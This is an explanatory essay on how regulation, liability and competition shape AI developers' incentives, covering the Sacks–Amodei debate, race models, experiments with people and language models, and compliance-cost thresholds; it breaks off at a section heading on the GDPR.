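# How Regulation and Market Design Shape the Incentives of AI Developers and Users

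## The debate and the parties it concerns

AI regulation consists of the laws and official practices that govern how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which one company trains at great expense and many others adapt for their own uses. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for developers of these models, and the European Union and China have their own AI laws.

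Politicians and executives disagree about how safety rules affect the companies subject to them. One camp sees a rule mainly as a handicap that slows the firms bound by it and lets exempt rivals pull ahead. The other looks first at what each company gains or loses by being careful. This camp holds that a rule can improve or worsen those incentives, depending on whom it binds, how strict it is and whether competitors face it too.

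### A medical assistant and its supply chain

The AI supply chain is the sequence of parties from chip maker to user. For an AI assistant that hospital doctors consult about drug doses and interactions, a chip maker designs the processors, and a cloud provider fills data centres with them and rents out computing time. A general-purpose developer uses that time to train a broad model. A specialist, here a medical software company, adapts the model with clinical guidelines and access to patient records, and sells the result to hospitals.

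| Party | Earns | Controls | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales of processors | Design and supply of chips | Export bans, a fall in demand |
| Cloud provider | Rent for computing time | Access to computing, security of the servers | Idle data centres, theft of a customer's model |
| General-purpose developer | Fees for use of the model | Training, built-in refusals, release dates | Training costs it cannot recover, lawsuits, a blocked release |
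| Specialist | Hospital subscriptions | Clinical data, instructions to the model, tests on medical cases | Lost contracts, lawsuits, changes in a model it does not own |
| Hospital and doctor | Time saved, better care | Whether to buy the product and follow its advice | Malpractice claims, loss of reputation |
| Patient | Better or cheaper treatment | Very little | Injury or death |

No single party controls whether the answer about a dose is right. The developer can make its model less likely to invent facts, but it does not see the hospital's records. The specialist knows the clinical setting but usually cannot retrain the underlying model. The patient, who has the most to lose from a wrong answer, is not a party to any of the contracts.

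Delay also affects the parties differently. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, pointed out that a developer recoups a significant fraction of its training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period. A specialist with a long hospital contract is under less of this pressure, though it may have to repeat its clinical tests for each new version of the model.

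A firm's place in the chain may also affect its politics. In *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, Harrison (2025) traced the big technology companies' views on open models to their revenue. He argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft favoured closed models because these helped them sell computing time, while Meta favoured models that anyone could download because it wanted better products for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Harrison inferred these motives from the companies' business models, without direct evidence, and he has a stake of his own as an investor in young companies.

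An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for the party choosing. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose that wrong answers from the assistant would cause $8 million of harm a year, and that $2 million of clinical testing would prevent $5 million of it. Counting everyone affected, the tests are well worth running. But if the specialist bears only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost contracts, testing saves it $1 million and costs it $2 million, so a specialist that looks only to profit will skip the tests. The other $4 million of preventable harm is an externality that falls on patients and their insurers.

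A government could respond by ordering the specialist to test. Such an order would be a safety standard, a minimum level of safety that the law requires of a named party. Standards are one part of market design, which covers the rules that decide who may sell, what buyers can see and who pays for harm. Changing another of those rules might also lead the specialist to test. If courts made it pay for 60 percent of the harm, testing would save it $3 million, and it would test without being ordered to.

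### The handicap argument

US Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the handicap argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He credited the American lead to an open regulatory environment that let companies experiment and invest, and predicted that over half of the roughly $700 billion in AI spending expected in 2028 would go to the United States.

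Vance argued that small firms fare worst under regulation. He said the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, leaves them with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some block European users instead. He also said that those who most want strict rules are very often companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a proposed safety rule serves the public or those companies.

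Vance left room for some safety policy. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted him saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window", and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Emergency blog post*, thought it plausible that Vance would accept very light rules, if any. The investment forecast is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the United States also has leading chip designers and plentiful venture capital, and Vance offered no comparison to separate their effect from that of light regulation.

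On a podcast, the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a world where only it and the US government decided who could use very powerful AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's approach to regulation in a long post on X. In August 2026, David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until that March and still advises the president, replied that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks predicted long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

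Together with Sacks's other statements, this makes a serious case. A developer waits for approval during the months when its model would earn the most. Part of its compliance cost (what it spends or forgoes to meet a rule) is the same whatever its size, so the burden is relatively heavier for small firms and fewer firms compete. Chinese developers face neither the wait nor the cost. According to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026), Sacks said in June that the United States led China by six to nine months. If he is right, a three-month wait for approval would use up between a third and a half of that lead.

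The argument can also apply to safety. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in some tests, and planned to let anyone download it. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules," Sacks wrote in a post covered by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). American regulators cannot directly control such a release. If a rule delayed American models, and those delays led American hospitals and software firms to use a model that no American body had tested, the rule would have slowed American developers without improving safety.

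Sacks also attacks Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means that a leading company persuades the government to adopt rules that it can easily meet but its competitors cannot. The charge is a reason to read a company's proposals closely, but a self-interested company can still propose a useful rule.

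### The case for binding tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. A qualified third party would have to test models trained with more than a set amount of computing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Either a public agency or private bodies under government inspection could run the tests.

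He concedes that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He learned from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy that, under a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little may take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. So he preferred disclosure rules until the dangers became clearer. For downstream uses of AI, with drug approval as his main example, he worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss important risks. Applied to the medical assistant, his approach would put the new burden on the general-purpose developer and add to the specialist's only cautiously.

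Amodei responded to concerns about regulatory capture in his August post, saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the federal testing he favours would be more rigorous for the most advanced models. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he agreed that AI tends to concentrate power but attributed this to scaling laws, the observed pattern by which models improve as developers spend more resources on them.

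Sacks was unpersuaded, and on November 30 he objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps that go into a model. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, so the rule could reach developers well behind the frontier. On this point the two men disagree less about principle than about where to set the threshold. A threshold near the frontier would exempt most small developers, unlike one far below it.

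Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation by comparing AI with other industries. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn added that this is less true since California passed its law. Yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. He granted that food rules somewhat limit their number and that big chains probably comply more easily. Car making is fairly concentrated, but he did not think regulation was the main reason.

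These cases are good evidence that competition can survive safety rules, but they are less helpful for judging competition with China. A sandwich shop competes with other shops under the same inspectors, and a foreign car maker must meet American standards before it can sell in America, so these rules bind every seller in the market. A release licence that binds only American developers could drive customers to foreign rivals, especially when they can download a foreign model. Kahn also recalled that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict controls on nuclear material. That case is closer because it involved a foreign rival, but the main rivals were governments, which weren't competing for customers.

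### The incentive view as a testable claim

Sacks and Amodei both expect companies to respond to incentives. In September, Sacks argued that market pressure and product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm from defective products, already discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He therefore saw no need to add an approval regime. Amodei thinks those pressures are too weak for the gravest risks.

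The incentive view turns that shared assumption into a testable claim that a rule changes the best choice of each party in the supply chain, including parties it does not name. In the invented example, the specialist pays for 60 percent of the harm and therefore tests, which leaves $3 million of harm a year. A new law then requires the general-purpose developer to screen its model for medical errors. The screening prevents $2 million of harm, all of which the specialist's tests would have caught anyway, so those tests now prevent only a further $3 million. They would save the specialist $1.8 million but still cost it $2 million, so it drops them. Harm rises to $6 million a year, even though the developer named in the law has become more careful.

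A rule backfires when it makes the final product less safe. The same law could also succeed if the developer's screening prevented $6 million of harm, because only $2 million would remain even if the specialist did no testing.

To test the claim against a real rule, a researcher would watch whether parties the rule doesn't regulate change their behavior once it takes effect, such as whether specialists test more or less, hospitals change suppliers, or exempt rivals release earlier. If none of them does, and the regulated firm only pays more and releases later, the handicap view describes the rule better. The incentive view also has a weakness, because "it depends" fits any result. It is informative only when its advocates specify in advance who will respond and in which direction.

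### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei comes from treating three questions as one: whether a rule slows a single firm, whether it slows the whole industry, and whether it makes the outcome safer.

Having to wait for approval would probably slow a firm down. Amodei accepts this, and even presents slowing the leading companies as an advantage of his proposals. Proof that a testing rule had cost Anthropic several weeks of revenue would therefore not count against him.

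Whether the industry slows depends on what other developers do. Smaller ones might fill the gap, and the technology would then advance at much the same pace under different leaders. It also depends on whether "the industry" means American or global AI, since a rule could slow American AI and leave the world's progress almost unchanged.

The effect of a rule also depends on what it replaces. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Later that month, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A developer can plan for a written test with a known timetable more easily than for a sudden order, so replacing such orders with a statute might even speed up releases.

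On safety, the answer depends on the type of harm. None of Amodei's four areas covers a wrong drug dose, so a model could pass every test he proposes and still give a doctor dangerous advice. Liability suits that case fairly well because there is an injured patient, a company that sold the product and a court that can order payment. It works much less well for an epidemic that someone engineers with a model's help, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

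## How competition between developers affects spending on safety

Even without a safety rule, a developer has to decide how careful to be, and its rivals affect that decision. Suppose two labs compete for a new market that only one can win, and the winner's profit is 100. Each lab can be careful or can rush. If both are careful, they have equal chances, so each expects a profit of 50. If both rush, their chances are still equal, but a 30 percent risk of an accident that wipes out the profit reduces what each expects to 35. If only one rushes, the accident risk is 15 percent, and the rushing lab has an 80 percent chance of winning if there is no accident, so it expects 68 and the careful lab expects 17.

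| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A expects 50, B expects 50 | A expects 17, B expects 68 |
| Lab A rushes | A expects 68, B expects 17 | A expects 35, B expects 35 |

Lab A does better by rushing, whether or not Lab B rushes. It expects 68 instead of 50 if Lab B is careful, and 35 instead of 17 if Lab B rushes. Lab B faces the same choice, so both rush and each expects 35, although each would expect 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. The labs don't need to be reckless or misinformed to reach this outcome, since both know the odds exactly.

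Rushing gains a lab 18 whether its rival rushes or takes care, so any penalty above 18 makes taking care the better choice. With a penalty of 20, a lab that rushes expects 48 against a careful rival and 15 against a rushing one, less in each case than if it took care. Both labs therefore take care, so neither pays the penalty and each expects 50 instead of 35.

The result is different if the penalty binds only Lab A. Lab B still rushes, but Lab A is careful because it now expects 17 from care and 15 from rushing. The accident risk falls from 30 to 15 percent, but Lab A's expected profit falls by half to 17, while Lab B's rises to 68. Sacks's warning about China describes a case much like this one.

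All these numbers are invented, and different ones can produce a different game. Suppose the accident risk is 40 percent when one lab rushes and 60 percent when both do. Rushing against a careful rival now has a payoff of 48, slightly less than the 50 from staying careful. If the rival rushes, rushing is still better, with a payoff of 20 instead of 12. Each lab does best by copying the other, so both will be careful if they trust each other and rush if they don't. Much of the theory of AI races is about which of these games developers are in.

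### The number of competitors

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the paper's model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

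In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than watching a rival win. The expected loss from the cut is ε/*n*, because the team's own precautions matter only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. Setting the expected gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

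When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 percent risk of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to guard against a disaster if it wins. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, eliminates the risk with two teams and reduces it to 60 percent with five.

In this model, information about capabilities increases risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, the teams are perfectly safe if they know nothing about their capabilities. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that learns it is weak compensates by skimping on safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must limit its caution to stay ahead.

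More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at one half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom comes first among five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so the only disadvantage of spending on safety is falling behind in the race. If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it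 does.

They also find that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms keep racing. In a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

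Racing to build AGI can be rational even when the winner expects a loss. Suppose AGI earns the winner 100 if it goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The winner expects to gain 60 and lose 80, for a net loss of 20, while a loser expects to lose 80. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the one that does.

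The critical number of firms also matters for policies that restrict computing power. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more work on both speed and safety. They add to the danger only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The three economists also see merit in a cautious public project that would encourage private firms to slow down.

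Vance would presumably see a policy of limiting entry as favoring companies that already dominate the market. The case for it also assumes a fixed pool of resources. But new entrants often bring their own investors and computing contracts, so keeping them out would deprive the industry of their money as well as their competition.

The model also helps explain why AI companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that firms may want common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In the two-lab game, a penalty that binds both labs leaves each better off by 15. This motive is selfish, but unlike the one Sacks attributes to Anthropic, it doesn't require the rule to hurt anyone else. A firm might have both motives.

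### Whether a bigger danger slows the race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large shared danger wouldn't make everyone stop. In the AGI calculation above, winning was better than losing by 60. If each firm lost 2,000 in the catastrophe instead of 200, the difference would still be 60, because the loss falls equally on winner and loser. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In his model, a larger shared catastrophe even widens the range of conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss, and smaller disasters along the way don't deter them. He proposes private liability and a duty on the winner to share the prize.

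This holds only if a firm cannot reduce the danger by holding back. In the two-lab game, a firm can reduce it, because one careful lab halves the accident risk. If an accident in that game cost each lab an additional sum of more than 120, taking care would be each lab's best choice whatever the other did. So the question is partly empirical and depends on how much safer the world would be if one leading developer slowed down and the others did not.

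Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the opposite happens and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, because the players in their model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for both outcomes by letting two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which such a disaster tends to happen)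 may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

The outcome depends on a single summary of the danger, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Racing is an equilibrium.
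- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances no longer is.

When both firms speed up, each gains α from its own progress and loses β to its rival's, so each gives up α − β if they slow down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up all of α, so the danger must be greater to justify doing so, which is why the two cutoffs differ.

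In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level at the threshold, each firm's future is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit when both pace and about 0.34 when both race. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout. This is the same copying problem as in the second version of the two-lab game.

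Faster safety research keeps the threshold closer to the frontier. It also makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm gains less growth by racing ahead of the threshold. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patient firms also find it easier to cooperate.

Even in the low-hazard case, the hazard can be far greater than the public would accept. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so "low" means low compared with what they earn by racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier if they took some account of losses to society.

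### What rivals can see

All this assumes that each firm can watch the other. AI developers use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. A rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that has been pacing can race in secret for *L* and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival responds. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot win the lead back.

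Secrecy matters most in the middle range of danger. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff and holds above the upper one, whatever the delay. Between the cutoffs, there can be a longest delay at which pacing still holds. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. The paper suggests that a third-party evaluator (an outside body that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices) could shorten the delay by working inside the company, and names the research group METR as an example.

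Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the firms use the information differently. In the 2013 model, each team sees how strong its rivals are, sets its safety level once and cannot react later. It can use the information only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In the newer model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. Developers make decisions repeatedly, so the newer model fits them better on this point, although a one-off chance to take a decisive lead would be closer to the older one.

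Transparency has a drawback even when firms can react. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can permanently stop developing but may learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If they learn this too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Faster detection makes it possible to stop, but it also tempts each firm to let the other stop first. In the paper, firms are also unsure whether their rival is rational or would never stop. When they have little trust that the rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When they have moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because a firm loses little by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. Much faster detection restores that equilibrium.

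The paper opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab would still want to rush after its rival had stopped. But they are weak evidence, because an executive can endorse a hypothetical pause without committing to anything.

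Warnings can also fail because labs don't trust each other. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two labs, each with private evidence about an approaching danger. A lab that shares its evidence may seem to be exaggerating to slow its competitor. Labs that fear losing their position may also set their risk threshold for acting so high that they never act.

### When competition makes products safer

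In the models so far, a careless developer loses from an accident only if the accident ruins the prize or the whole industry, and customers never leave it for a safer rival. Suppose some customers do leave in the original two-lab game, and this cuts the rushing lab's chance of beating a careful one from 80 to 55 percent. Against a careful rival, rushing then has an expected payoff of about 47, compared with 50 for care. Against a rushing rival, care yields 38 and rushing 35. Both labs are therefore careful without any penalty, provided that buyers can tell which lab has rushed. The "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for relies on rewards of this kind.

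*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes specialists that build on the same general-purpose model and compete for customers. Accidents such as unqualified advice cost a specialist money through lost reputation or penalties, and safety work reduces that cost on every sale. A specialist with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking business from its competitors. By Tsoy's formula, when two specialists sell moderately similar products, a given saving raises a specialist's sales by a third more if it alone makes the saving than if both do. With five specialists, the increase is more than twice as large if only one makes the saving than if all five do. Each specialist therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

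For the medical assistant, competition between software companies could therefore lead to more clinical testing, as long as they lose contracts over wrong doses. The developer of the underlying model may still invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that work. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, excluding catastrophes. This matters because a hospital can change suppliers after a few bad answers, but a catastrophe on the scale that Tan describes may leave no customers to switch.

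Competition can make firms deploy AI too late as well as too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare when competing firms deploy with the timing that would maximise their joint profit. If being first brings a large advantage, firms deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and if several do so, too few enter the market. For example, a hospital software company might let a competitor find out first how doctors react to an AI's advice on doses. A leading developer seems less likely to wait with its main model, because so much of the model's income comes in the first few months.

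In theory, then, whether competition reduces safety depends on specifics that would have to be measured, such as the size of the advantage from being first and how much of the harm falls on the firm that caused it. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attempts a calibrated estimate of such forces, but most of these papers predict only the direction of an effect.

### Race experiments with people and language models

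Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

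After the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60 percent, and a separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

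The title's claim comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which the researchers did after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds of that player choosing unsafely were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice.

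The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that included the player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that did not. The pattern disappeared or reversed among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe. The word "drives" in the paper's title is too strong, because these results are associations. The researchers warn of this themselves, since a player's position depends on everything both players did before.

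The payoffs may partly explain people's choices. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90 percent, one unsafe move carries only a 10 percent risk. A few unsafe choices were a good bet in every group, so people had a reason to make them even if they didn't fear falling behind.

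In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game. The team, which included both researchers from the July study, compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

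GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but nothing in the state of the race predicted its choices well, whereas the opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent). When the instructions described the company's executive as risk-seeking, the order reversed, with 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Adding players did not consistently raise or lower the rate of unsafe choices, so the results do not support the idea that a more crowded race is always less safe.

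The team also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its rate of unsafe choices ranged from 0 to about 33 percent depending on the story used to present the same game. Larger models may track the game much better, so this doesn't invalidate their results. Still, a plausible series of moves is poor evidence that a model has a strategy, and the differences between models may partly reflect how each one interprets the word "unsafe".

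### From a laboratory game to real firms

An experiment like the one in July can show whether people respond to a rival's behaviour when the researcher has fixed the rewards. Nobody observing the real industry can fix them, which is why the experiment's evidence of imitation is relevant to firms. It can't show how strongly a company would respond, because a company has a board, lawyers and safety staff, and its decisions unfold over months with billions of dollars at stake.

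The experiment also leaves out two things that the theory depends on. First, every participant had a rival. Without a comparison group of people developing the same technology alone, the results cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Second, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh are about disasters that strike both competitors, and the case for regulation rests largely on harm to people outside the race. An experiment that varied the number of rivals, or made one player's accident cost the other player money, would test those theories much more directly.

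There is little evidence from real developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, warns that a developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. A better test would compare how long developers spent testing their models before and after a rival's surprise release. If competition reduces care, testing times should fall after such a release, with the largest fall at the company that has just lost the lead. Developers hold most of the records needed for this comparison.

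## What safety rules cost, and who bears the cost

In the race models, taking care slows a lab down. Safety rules also slow firms down, and they cost money. How much they hold back innovation depends on how much firms have to pay, when they have to pay it, and which firms pay.

Suppose a law requires every company that sells an AI medical assistant to compile a clinical safety file each year. The file costs $300,000, mostly for doctors' and lawyers' time, however many hospitals use the product. Three companies that specialize in these assistants each keep a tenth of their revenue as profit.

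| Yearly revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200,000 | Loss of $100,000 | 150% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $700,000 | 30% |
| $200 million | $20 million | $19.7 million | 1.5% |

The smallest firm has to raise its prices, find an investor who will cover its losses, or close. Anyone thinking of starting a similar company will make the same calculation and may decide not to. The largest firm could even gain from the rule, since it recovers the whole cost once it wins $3 million of sales from rivals that close.

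Delay and uncertainty add to the cost of safety rules. A startup with enough cash for a year may not survive a six-month review, during which it pays its staff and sells nothing. If nobody knows whether the law covers a product, an investor may wait a year to find out, even if complying would probably cost little.

Rules can also change what firms choose to research, and compliance budgets don't include the cost of the research that is lost. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) recall in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that engineers in the 1950s were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety regulation favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for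 safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar danger in limiting the size of AI models, because there is growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with what users intend.

### Thresholds and the incentive to stay small

A government can spare small firms by exempting them, but the exemption can discourage firms just below the threshold from growing slightly past it. If the safety file is compulsory only above $5 million in revenue, a specialist just below that line makes a profit of about $500,000. At $6 million in revenue its profit falls to $300,000, and it needs $8 million to earn as much as before. An improvement that would add $1 million in sales is therefore no longer worth making, though one that would double sales still is.

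France has a threshold like this at 50 employees. A company that reaches it must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French firms stay just below the threshold. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, examined whether those firms also innovate less.

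They found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded to events outside their control. When demand grew in foreign markets to which a firm already exported, the firm usually innovated more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less.

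The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. In the model, the labour rules have the same effect as a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the pattern around 50 employees.

Only incremental patents declined. Radical ones did not, whether the economists identified them by later citations or by the novelty of their text. The medical example suggests that this is because a firm that is going to cross the threshold has a reason to aim well beyond it. However, Aghion and his co-authors cite Griffith and Macartney's comparison of multinational firms across countries, which found that stricter employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The kind of innovation that regulation reduces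 may therefore depend on the rule or the country.

### Apps and venture capital after the GDPR

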